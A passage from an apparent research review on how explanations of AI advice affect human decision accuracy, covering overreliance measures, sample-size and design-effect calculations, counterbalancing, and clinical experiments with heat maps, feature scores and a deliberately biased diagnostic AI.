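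The narrower measures are better for judging how advice affects people. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when someone's first answer already matches the advice, their final answer doesn't show whether they relied on it. The broader measures need no first answer, so they suit experiments in which people see the advice straight away. They also correspond to the formula. In a task with two options, overreliance is 100% minus the share correct when the AI is wrong, and underreliance is 100% minus the share correct when the AI is right.

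Asking people for a first answer may make them reluctant to revise it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) raises the possibility that it also leads experts to pay less attention to the advice that follows. If clinicians will see the AI's answer immediately in practice, an experiment that has them answer first may underestimate overreliance.

Explanations seem able to improve one of the narrower measures while worsening another. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples corrected more of their own mistakes than people who saw feature attributions, but kept fewer of their correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The confidence intervals were very wide, and the one for the second effect ran from 1.0% to 24.6%.

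How often people follow the AI is a poor measure of their performance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. They score 100% if they override exactly its errors, but 33.3% if they override only correct advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI equally often but chooses the best cases in which to do so. Any shortfall against that benchmark comes from failing to tell good advice from bad, and the remaining loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.

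### An experiment on switching from right to wrong

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted changed answers directly. They asked 200 people to say whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was originally 98% accurate, so the team altered some of its input data to make it wrong half the time, aiming for errors that people could notice.

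Across both groups, the average participant switched from right to wrong 0.995 times and from wrong to right 0.600 times, a net loss of about 0.4 correct answers in 12. Harm was likely because the advice was no better than a coin toss. These counts don't show that people accept bad advice more readily than good advice, because participants may have had more chances to accept bad advice. If they were right 70% of the time on their own, they would have disagreed with the AI on about 4.2 cars when they were right and 1.8 when they were wrong. They would then have accepted 24% of the bad advice they disagreed with and 33% of the good advice they disagreed with.

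The explanation had little detectable effect. People in the explanation group switched from right to wrong about 0.3 more times on average than the others, a correlation of 0.105 between group and switching. With 200 people, a correlation below roughly 0.14 could be due to chance.

Matschak and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations can encourage overreliance. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it transparent tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Those attitudes were associated with more switches from right answers to wrong ones, although transparency by itself was associated with fewer. This is plausible, but the team assigned only the explanations at random. It measured the attitudes after the task, so people may have reported more trust because they had often deferred to the AI.

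### Why trust and prediction can't replace performance

Measuring performance takes time and money, so many researchers instead ask people whether they trust the AI, or test whether they can predict its answers. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried both methods alongside a real task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. In the real task, people looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time, and explained its advice either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to predict what the AI would decide.

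| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions about the meal when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions about the meal when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

In the prediction task, performance did not differ between the two types of explanation. In the decision task, people were much better at catching the AI's errors when the explanation showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients, yet they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. Preferences were reversed in the prediction task, so its results would also mislead researchers about which explanation people prefer when making decisions.

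Overall accuracy was about the same for the two explanations because their differences roughly cancelled out. Compared with the other explanation, similar meals raised accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by three when the AI was right. The formula shows, as the trust ratings could not, that similar meals would give higher overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 83% of the time.

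In this experiment, too, people did better when the advice came with an explanation. Unaided people were right 46% of the time, the advice-only group 68% and the explanation group 74% (p = 0.02). Only 19 people were in the advice-only group, and the analysis treated each person's 24 answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

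Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task misleads researchers because it forces people to study the explanation, while someone deciding about a meal can just glance at the advice. When the team asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Talking through each decision probably made them pay more attention to the explanations, so researchers should avoid collecting spoken comments from the same people whose performance they are measuring.

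Trust ratings predict some behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often (r = 0.425), though this accounted for only 18% of the variation. But following advice helps only when the advice is right. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on contrastive explanations, a measure of how connected people felt to the AI, which included trust, rose with both accuracy (r = 0.26) and overreliance (r = 0.22). How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

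Ratings sometimes agree with performance. The language model's rationales that raised accuracy on Cohen and colleagues' logic questions also received the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. But without the accuracy figures, nobody could have known that the ratings matched performance. Ratings are most useful for finding out whether people would choose to open an explanation, which a laboratory task can't measure if it shows them the explanation automatically.

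## How many participants are needed, and how to analyse the results

An experiment can compare the right groups on the right outcome and still have too few participants to detect what an explanation adds. For two groups of equal size, each group needs approximately

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the standardised mean difference, the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The 1.960 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists. *Statistical primer* lists the values for other choices.

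| Standardised difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.09 | about 1,940 |

The last row uses 0.09 because *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) reports this as the average added effect across earlier experiments.

Few experiments on specialists have close to 1,940 people per group. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested 101 radiologists in four groups of 23 to 30. The confidence intervals imply that individual radiologists' scores had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so a *d* of 0.09 would be a gain of about one point. An experiment with 100 such doctors in two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.56, or nearly 7 points. For the same chance, the difference has to be nearly 11 points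 with 40 doctors and at least 21 points with 10.

If the true effect is 0.09, the experiment with 100 doctors has about a 7% chance of producing a significant result. A significant result would also be misleading, because the observed difference would have to be at least 0.39, over four times the true effect. About one significant result in nine would point in the wrong direction. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) describes both problems in psychology, where journals are more likely to publish significant results. Small experiments can still detect the effects of unusually helpful explanations, such as the rationales that added 24 points on Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, but not those of average ones.

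Many researchers plan for a "medium" effect because a textbook calls it typical. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) did this for each of its tests and calculated sample sizes between 100 and 286. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, recommend considering what the comparison group receives when estimating the effect. In their field, comparing teaching with no teaching gives effect sizes of 0.7 to 1.0, while comparing two kinds of teaching often gives only 0.1 to 0.3. Comparing explained advice with advice alone is like comparing two kinds of teaching, because both groups receive advice. They also suggest planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice and treating published effects as upper bounds.

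### Why 2,020 answers are not 2,020 participants

The 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients, which makes 2,020 answers. Answers from the same radiologist are not independent, because some radiologists are more accurate than others. A radiologist's twentieth answer therefore provides less information about radiologists in general than a first answer from someone new.

The design effect measures how much information this costs:

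design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person judges 20 cases and ρ is, for illustration, 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 2,020 answers then carry as much information as about 700 independent answers (2,020 / 2.9). If ρ were 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 420.

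Giving each person more cases soon adds little information. At a ρ of 0.1, a person who judges 20 cases contributes the equivalent of 6.9 independent answers, and one who judges 40 contributes 8.2. The maximum is 10 however many cases a person judges, but doubling the number of people doubles the information.

The same formula applies when schools assign whole classes to a condition, with *m* as the number of students per class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.2. With classes of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so an experiment that needed 63 students per group needs about 123 per group, which is six or seven classes.

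The simplest remedy is to average each person's answers into one score and compare those scores, as the radiology trial did. The formula at the start of this section needs no further correction for repeated answers, because it is based on the number of people and the standard deviation of their scores.

Averaging over more cases per person makes *d* larger for the same improvement, because the scores contain less noise and so have a smaller standard deviation. Brysbaert and Stevens show this with data from 1,020 people who recognised words about 16 milliseconds faster after a related prompt. They found a *d* of 0.19 when they averaged over 20 words per person and 0.87 when they used all 420. Anyone who uses a *d* from an earlier experiment should therefore check how many cases each person judged, or plan in percentage points instead.

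### Treating readers and cases as samples

Averaging over participants reduces the effect of differences between people but not of differences between cases, because all the radiologists saw the same 20 patients. If the explanations happened to be unusually good for three of those patients, the whole explanation group would benefit, and recruiting more radiologists would not reveal that the result would have been different with another 20 patients.

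Multi-reader multi-case analysis, which is standard in radiology, treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. When every reader judges every case under both conditions, the variance of the estimated effect has three parts:

variance = A / readers + B / cases + C / (readers × cases)

A reflects how much the effect varies between readers, B reflects how much it varies between cases, and C reflects the remaining noise. Adding cases shrinks the last two parts but not the first.

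Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, work through an example in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. The outcome was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader rates a random ill patient as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Hillis and Schartz calculate how many patients a new study with five readers would need to detect a difference of 0.05 in this area with 80% power.

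| What the conclusion covers | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| These five readers, patients in general | 126 |
| Readers in general, these patients | 166 |
| Readers and patients in general | 213 |

A sixth reader would cut the last figure from 213 to 170. With only three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any conclusion about readers in general. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives 4 to 10 as the usual number in radiology. That can be enough to compare two scanners, but a typical explanation has a much smaller effect.

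The Obuchowski–Rockette method, a common form of this analysis, first calculates one score per reader per condition and then adjusts for everyone having read the same cases. A mixed model uses the individual answers instead. For right-or-wrong answers, it predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from the condition, the reader's ability and the case's difficulty. It should also let the effect of the explanation vary between readers and between cases, because otherwise the confidence interval can be too narrow. If each reader sees only one condition, the model can estimate how the effect varies between cases but not between readers. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for the area under the curve and a mixed model for accuracy.

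### Separate groups, or the same people twice

A within-subjects design tests the same people under both conditions. It needs fewer people than a between-subjects design, which tests separate groups, and the difference grows with *r*, the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. A between-subjects experiment needs 15.7 / *d*² people in each group, while a within-subjects one needs 15.7 × (1 − *r*) / *d*² in total. For a *d* of 0.5 and an *r* of 0.5, the within-subjects total is about 32 people (34 after a small-sample correction) instead of 126. For a *d* of 0.09 and the same *r*, it is about 970 instead of 3,880, which is still more specialists than most teams can recruit.

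The saving also appears in multi-reader studies. In the MRI example, eight radiologists reading 134 cases under both conditions would have the same power as 20 radiologists reading 135 cases under one condition each.

When the same people are tested under two conditions, the first can affect the second. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to judge 16 images of skin lesions with an AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images in the same order, this time with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Since everyone saw the explanations second, the 2.8-point gain includes any benefit from practice.

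Counterbalancing, where half the participants take the conditions in the opposite order, keeps practice from distorting the comparison. Suppose practice adds 3 points in the second session and the explanation adds 1. Participants who get the explanation second score 4 points higher with it than without it, while those who get it first score 2 points lower with it. With equal groups, the average of these differences is 1 point, which is the effect of the explanation.

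| | Advice only first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Score with advice only | 80 | 83 |
| Score with explanation | 84 | 81 |
| Difference | +4 | −2 |

The average of +4 and −2 is +1, the true effect. With only the first order, the experiment would have reported +4.

Counterbalancing does not remove carry-over, where one condition changes how people behave in the next. If people who start with explanations learn something from them that later raises their advice-only score from 83 to 84, their difference becomes −3 and the average falls from 1 to 0.5. The measured effect of explanations is then halved because people learned something useful from them. Haag excluded within-subjects experiments from the pooled analysis because of learning and carry-over.

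A washout period, a gap between the two sessions, gives people time to forget the cases. There is little agreement on how long it should be. In the systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, the studies that used a washout waited between a week and six months. *Bringing light to the reading room* used a gap of more than six months, citing a 2011 experiment in which images were clearly recognisable after a short gap. Chanda and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment as evidence that doctors remember images poorly. Showing people their earlier answers can also undo the washout, as in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, where radiology residents saw theirs when they read the mammograms again with AI after four weeks.

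A longer gap may do little to reduce carry-over, because participants who forget the cases may still remember what they learned to look for. If there are enough cases, it is better to split them into two sets of similar difficulty. Each participant judges one set with explanations and the other without, so nobody sees a case twice. Half the participants get explanations with the first set, and the other half get them with the second.

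### Who may stand in for whom

Crowd workers and students are much easier to recruit than doctors and security analysts. But a statistical result applies only to the population that the participants represent, as Hillis and Schartz stress for radiologists. A study of two thousand crowd workers can therefore provide a precise estimate for crowd workers but little evidence about doctors.

The error could go in either direction. Suppose an alert reports a login from an unexpected country, and the explanation mentions that the company's private network can make a local login look foreign. A student may learn this from the explanation and correctly dismiss the alert, while an analyst who already knew it gains nothing. With a heat map over a tumour, a neurosurgeon may benefit more than a layperson, who cannot judge whether the highlighted tissue matters and has to trust the AI.

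Even among specialists, the effect of experience is unclear. Chanda and colleagues found no correlation between dermatologists' years of experience and how much the explanations helped them (−0.08, p = 0.55). In an earlier study, they found that more experienced dermatologists benefited more, but they measured experience by how regularly the dermatologists used dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification. Neither result shows how laypeople would compare with dermatologists.

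Researchers can reasonably replace specialists with other participants when the task needs no specialist knowledge, or when the participants resemble the people who will use the system, as ordinary email users do in a phishing experiment. They can also use crowd workers to discard confusing versions of an explanation before taking up specialists' limited time. To show that an explanation helps doctors, they still need to test it with doctors. Researchers who tested students should write "students" rather than "analysts" in the title or abstract.

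### Preregistration and exclusions

A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers file before they see the results. For an experiment on explanations, it should name the main outcome, the two groups in the main comparison, the number of participants, the statistical model, the subgroups and the rules for excluding people. Without such a plan, researchers can try several analyses and report only the one that gave a significant result. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. Haag notes that preregistration is uncommon in many of the relevant fields, and did not mark a study down if a missing plan was the only concern.

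The plan should also specify whether tests are one-sided or two-sided. The radiology trial was preregistered, but it used one-sided tests for its main group comparisons, which halves the p-value when the difference is in the expected direction. The two-sided results from its regressions are the ones to compare with other experiments.

Excluding participants can bias a result even when they were randomly assigned. Suppose each group starts with 40 people, 30 careful ones who average 80% and 10 impatient ones who average 60%, for a group average of 75%. If the impatient people in the explanation group quit because the explanations are long, and the analysis excludes them, that group's average rises to 80%. The explanations then seem to add 5 points even though they helped no one.

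Dropout could bias the results if longer explanations lead more people to quit. In the radiology trial, the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, against 63 for the standard output. Of the 156 people who agreed to join, 42 did not finish, 11 failed an attention check and two were duplicates. Researchers should report how many people left each group and repeat the analysis with everyone who supplied usable data. Haag treated exclusions after random assignment as a source of bias, and found larger added effects in studies at higher risk of bias.

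### Subgroups and results that are not significant

Chanda and colleagues ran their experiment in two parts, tracking eye movements with webcams in one and a dedicated device in the other. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.2 points in the webcam part (51 people, p = 0.018) and by 2.3 points in the other (25 people, p = 0.31). The difference between these gains is 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points estimated from the p-values, so it could easily be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that explanations worked only in the webcam part.

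To claim that an explanation helps one subgroup more than another, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly. With two subgroups of equal size, detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect. Most experiments that are just large enough for their main question are therefore far too small to test whether explanations help trainees more than experts, or the reverse.

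A single non-significant result is also easy to misread. Radiologists who saw the language model's standard output scored 5.0 points higher than unaided radiologists (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8, p = 0.150). The paper calls the two groups' accuracy "comparable". The 5-point gain is the best estimate of the advice's effect, but the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly 2 points, no effect, or a gain of nearly 12. A gain of 12 points would mean two or three more correct diagnoses out of 20, which is too large a difference to call comparable.

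To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need to decide in advance what range of differences counts as negligible, then obtain a confidence interval that lies entirely within that range. If the limit is 2 points either way and scores have a standard deviation of 12, this takes about 277 people per group, even if the observed difference is zero. Calculating the experiment's power after seeing a non-significant result does not help, because the confidence interval already shows which effects remain plausible.

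## Clinicians shown heat maps, annotations and feature scores

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, neurosurgeons gained 5.2 points from the AI's tumour grade and 0.8 points from the heat map. The map rarely helped them correct the AI's mistakes. After seeing the AI's grade, the neurosurgeons gave the same wrong grade as the AI in 47 decisions. The map led them to correct three of these, but in two other decisions they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. In 39 of the 47, they had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's grade, so the map would have had to reveal their own error as well as the AI's.

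This experiment was one of only eight studies, about 16% of the total, that the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated as having a low risk of bias.

### Heat maps and outlines

Heat maps helped radiologists in one experiment. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, randomly assigned 113 US radiologists to two groups and gave them 35 minutes to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Seven of the X-rays had at least one lesion. Both groups saw the same AI score for each X-ray, from 0 (almost certainly a lesion) to 100 (almost certainly none), and knew that a score below 90 indicated a suspected lesion. One group also saw a heat map of the regions that most affected the score. Because the map was the only difference between the groups, the experiment isolates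 the effect of adding the explanation. It had no group working without AI.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Specificity (calculated from the rows above) | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI scores followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Wrong AI scores overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

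The heat map raised radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (p = 0.01, 95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 8 points). The whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists with the map correctly cleared about four more of the 43 healthy X-rays, but they did not find more lesions. They took no longer over each X-ray than those without it.

The last two rows suggest why. Radiologists with the map followed the AI more often when it was right, by 9.7 points, and also when it was wrong, by 6.9 points. If the map had only made them more willing to follow the AI, right or wrong, the two figures would be equal. They are close, so much of the benefit probably came from greater willingness to follow an AI that was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. But the 6.9-point figure comes from only five X-rays, so the map may have helped radiologists tell right scores from wrong ones either more or less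 than these figures suggest.

Adding a location lowered accuracy in another experiment. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images under each of five conditions, always in this order:

1. no AI
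2. the AI's diagnosis
3. the diagnosis with a probability for each category
4. the same information with the estimated location of the tumour
5. the same again, with the location divided into areas of high and low confidence

Accuracy was 73.6% when clinicians saw only the diagnosis and almost the same when they also saw the probabilities, which count as advice here. It was 7.3 points lower when they saw the location as well (p = 0.005) and 6.8 points lower in the last condition (p = 0.009). In the last condition, clinicians also took longer and found the AI's suggestions harder to understand.

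Rezaeian and colleagues warn that the harm from explanations may outweigh the benefits. The fixed order makes this hard to assess, because clinicians had already judged 30 images before they saw the first location and may have been tired. If the later images were harder, or the AI was less accurate on them, the clinicians' accuracy would have fallen anyway. With ten images per condition, a single extra AI error lowers accuracy by ten percentage points for anyone who follows the AI every time. The marked location also may not explain the AI's diagnosis, because one neural network estimated where the tumour was and another classified the image.

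Both experiments showed the AI's answer before or alongside the location. Jin and colleagues suggest comparing this with showing the explanation first. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed the explanation first to 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students. Each participant looked for abnormalities in three examinations from a set of 21, all X-rays of the arm, hand or fingers. They answered first without help, then after seeing a heat map, and finally after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

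Average accuracy was 52.2% without help, 52.8% with the map and 60.6% with the diagnosis. Participants always saw the map before the diagnosis, so the experiment does not isolate what an explanation adds to advice. When an abnormality was present, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the map (p = 0.015), then rose to 72.4% after they saw the diagnosis. A map of this kind can highlight the area behind a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", so a participant who sees only the map has to guess which it means. Many participants used mobile phones, which may help explain why unaided accuracy was close to chance.

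### Named features, feature scores and similar images

The neurosurgeons complained that their heat map showed a location without giving a reason. Chanda and colleagues tested dermatologists with an AI that gave both. It named a visual feature that dermatologists already use to tell melanoma from a harmless mole, and outlined where the feature appeared on the lesion. A dermatologist could then check the outlined area for the feature.

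Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image out of 16 per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Practice could easily account for the gain, because the explanations always came second. The sessions were three weeks apart on average and nobody knew that the images were the same, so the dermatologists probably remembered few of them, but they had become familiar with the task and the AI.

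The dermatologists also followed the AI more often in the second session, at least in the part of the study that used a dedicated eye-tracking device. With explanations, they disagreed with it on 45 of 400 decisions, down from 58 of 400 without them, and got about nine more decisions right. This implies that they agreed with the AI about 11 more times when it was right and two more times when it was wrong. As with the radiologists, following the AI more often would be more useful with an accurate AI than with a poor one.

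Chanda and colleagues used eye tracking to study how dermatologists used the explanations. Without explanations, dermatologists fixed their gaze on an average of 14.2 points per image when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. They looked at more points when they disagreed, by about the same amount in both sessions. The increase with explanations is hard to interpret because the screen had more on it to look at. Chanda and colleagues also note that eye tracking can't show why someone looked at something.

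An earlier experiment by the same group found a smaller, statistically insignificant gain from explanations. In that experiment, the AI listed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones, and dermatologists also had to rate their confidence and trust. The later experiment showed only the feature the AI detected with the highest confidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the longer list may have confused people. This is plausible but untested, since the AI's accuracy also differed between the two experiments.

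Feature scores can give doctors reasons they can check when there is no image. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested them with eight clinicians who chose insulin doses for 40 patients with type 2 diabetes. They chose each dose first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with that dose and the ten factors that had most influenced it, such as recent blood glucose readings, with at least a week between stages. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

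| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose and feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The scores reduced the average error by 0.12 units, which was not statistically significant. Because the scores always came last, some of the reduction may be due to practice. Only the difference between the full system and no AI was significant, and that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. He and colleagues report that accuracy improved significantly among the four junior clinicians but not the four senior ones. Groups of four are too small to establish that experience caused this difference.

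Unusually, He and colleagues built medical knowledge into the method that produced the scores. This made the explanations less likely to present, for example, a rise in blood glucose as a reason to lower the dose. Specialists then judged 74.3% of the listed factors to be fully correct, up from 52.5%. The change makes an explanation easier to accept, but it could also hide a fault in the dosing model. If the model did lower the dose when glucose rose, a clinician would want to know, and the corrected explanation might not show it.

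On ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the scores with shuffled ones that made no medical sense. The benefit to clinicians, measured by accuracy and confidence combined, shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for junior clinicians. The content of the scores therefore affected clinicians' decisions, or at least their confidence. The genuine scores may still have had no benefit, because misleading scores can do harm either way.

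Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, compared a heat map with example X-rays, which are easier to check. They showed 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, 12 chest X-rays each. Every physician judged three X-rays without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map, and three with the diagnosis and four other X-rays that doctors had confirmed as examples of the same condition. The researchers assigned X-rays to these four setups at random. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays.

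| | AI right | AI wrong | All cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and similar X-rays | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The paper gives 70% as the overall accuracy with similar X-rays, but that figure matches the accuracy for cases where the AI was right. Across all cases, similar X-rays raised diagnostic accuracy by about 3 points and the heat map did not raise it. The confidence interval for each accuracy in the first two columns extends at least 12 points on either side, so the true difference between the two could be much larger or in the opposite direction.

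Without AI, physicians were right on only 24% of the X-rays that the AI got wrong (first row), so those cases were hard to begin with. This suggests a simpler reason for the low accuracy on them than Solomon and colleagues' interpretation that physicians trusted the AI too much.

The similar X-rays are also only partly an explanation in this report's sense. They show what the suggested condition looks like, which would be just as relevant if a colleague had suggested it, but they give little information about why the AI chose that condition for this patient. A doctor can still use them to check the answer, which is often not possible with a heat map.

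### Explanations of a biased AI

An explanation should be most useful when the AI relies on something irrelevant to the diagnosis, because a doctor who sees this can ignore the advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them. The clinicians were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

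Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased the AI that made some of the predictions, and the image-based explanations made the bias visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of an explanation for patients over 80 that highlighted low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points compared with no AI, and that explanations did not offset the harm. When the AI was unbiased, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by 4.4 points compared with no AI. That gain includes the effect of the predictions, so it does not show how much the explanations added.

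This is stronger evidence than the neurosurgeons' failure to catch the AI's errors. Their heat maps often looked reasonable even when the grade was wrong, so they may have had no visible sign of a mistake. In this trial the explanations did show signs of the AI's error, and clinicians still followed the advice too often. Some may not have looked closely. Others may have seen a highlighted bone without realising what it implied, because an image can show which area the AI used but not what the AI concluded from it. A sentence such as "the AI is treating low bone density as a sign of pneumonia" would state that conclusion directly, though the trial did not test one.

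### How individual clinicians differ

An average effect near zero can mean that an explanation did nothing, or that it helped some doctors and hindered others. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues looked for such differences at the University of Oxford. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head, with 65 images at each of three stages. They worked first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of the AI's training images. For example, it could support an estimate of 30 weeks by matching regions to those of a 30-week fetus in the training images.

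The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days. Nicolson and colleagues report a p-value of 0.6 for the change from 15.7 to 14.3, but their test treated the two stages as if different people had taken part. A paired test on the ten individual changes gives a p-value of about 0.35. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7.

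Behind the average change of 1.4 days, the individual changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Six clinicians improved and four got worse. Much of the difference seems to come from how closely they followed the AI:

- One clinician's estimates fell within the AI's suggested range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards. That clinician's error fell by 7.1 days.
- Another went the other way, from 97% to 69%, and the error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".
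- Two stayed within the AI's range on every image at both stages. Their errors changed by only 1.1 and 0.4 days.

The AI was more accurate than a typical participant, so following it was usually the better choice and losing interest in it hurt performance. If the AI had been poor, an explanation that put people off it in the same way would have counted as a success.

Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error, p = 0.014). But nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. No group repeated the second stage without explanations, so some of the changes might have happened anyway as clinicians grew more or less willing to use the AI.

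Estimating age by eye was unfamiliar to all ten, because sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart. Expertise might matter more in a task that some doctors do every day. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using advice with or without an annotation on the image. The analysis covered 222 physicians and six X-rays. Annotations significantly improved the accuracy of internal-medicine and emergency doctors but not of radiologists.

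A significant effect in only one group doesn't establish that the two groups responded differently. Because the advice was correct, the experiment also couldn't show whether annotations make non-radiologists follow wrong advice too. The result is still plausible, since an emergency doctor may not know where on an X-ray to look for a small abnormality, while a radiologist has probably found it already.

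### Does it matter what the explanation shows?

The most obvious explanation for these conflicting results is that clinicians need medical reasons they can check, and that a location alone is not enough. The table lists the experiments that report a figure for the added effect, starting with those that showed only a location.

| Experiment | Explanation | Added effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
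| Jin and colleagues | Heat map | +0.8 points, not significant | Explanation always last |
| Senoner and colleagues | Heat map | +4.7 points | AI wrong on only five X-rays |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Tumour location | −7.3 points | Fixed order, ten images per condition |
| Solomon and colleagues | Heat map | About 0 points | Three X-rays per person per condition |
| Solomon and colleagues | Similar X-rays | About +3 points | Three X-rays per person per condition |
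| Chanda and colleagues | Named feature and its location | +2.8 points | Explanation always second |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Similar parts of other images | 1.4 days less error, not significant | Ten clinicians, explanation always last |
| He and colleagues | Feature scores | 0.12 units less error, not significant | Eight clinicians, explanation always last |

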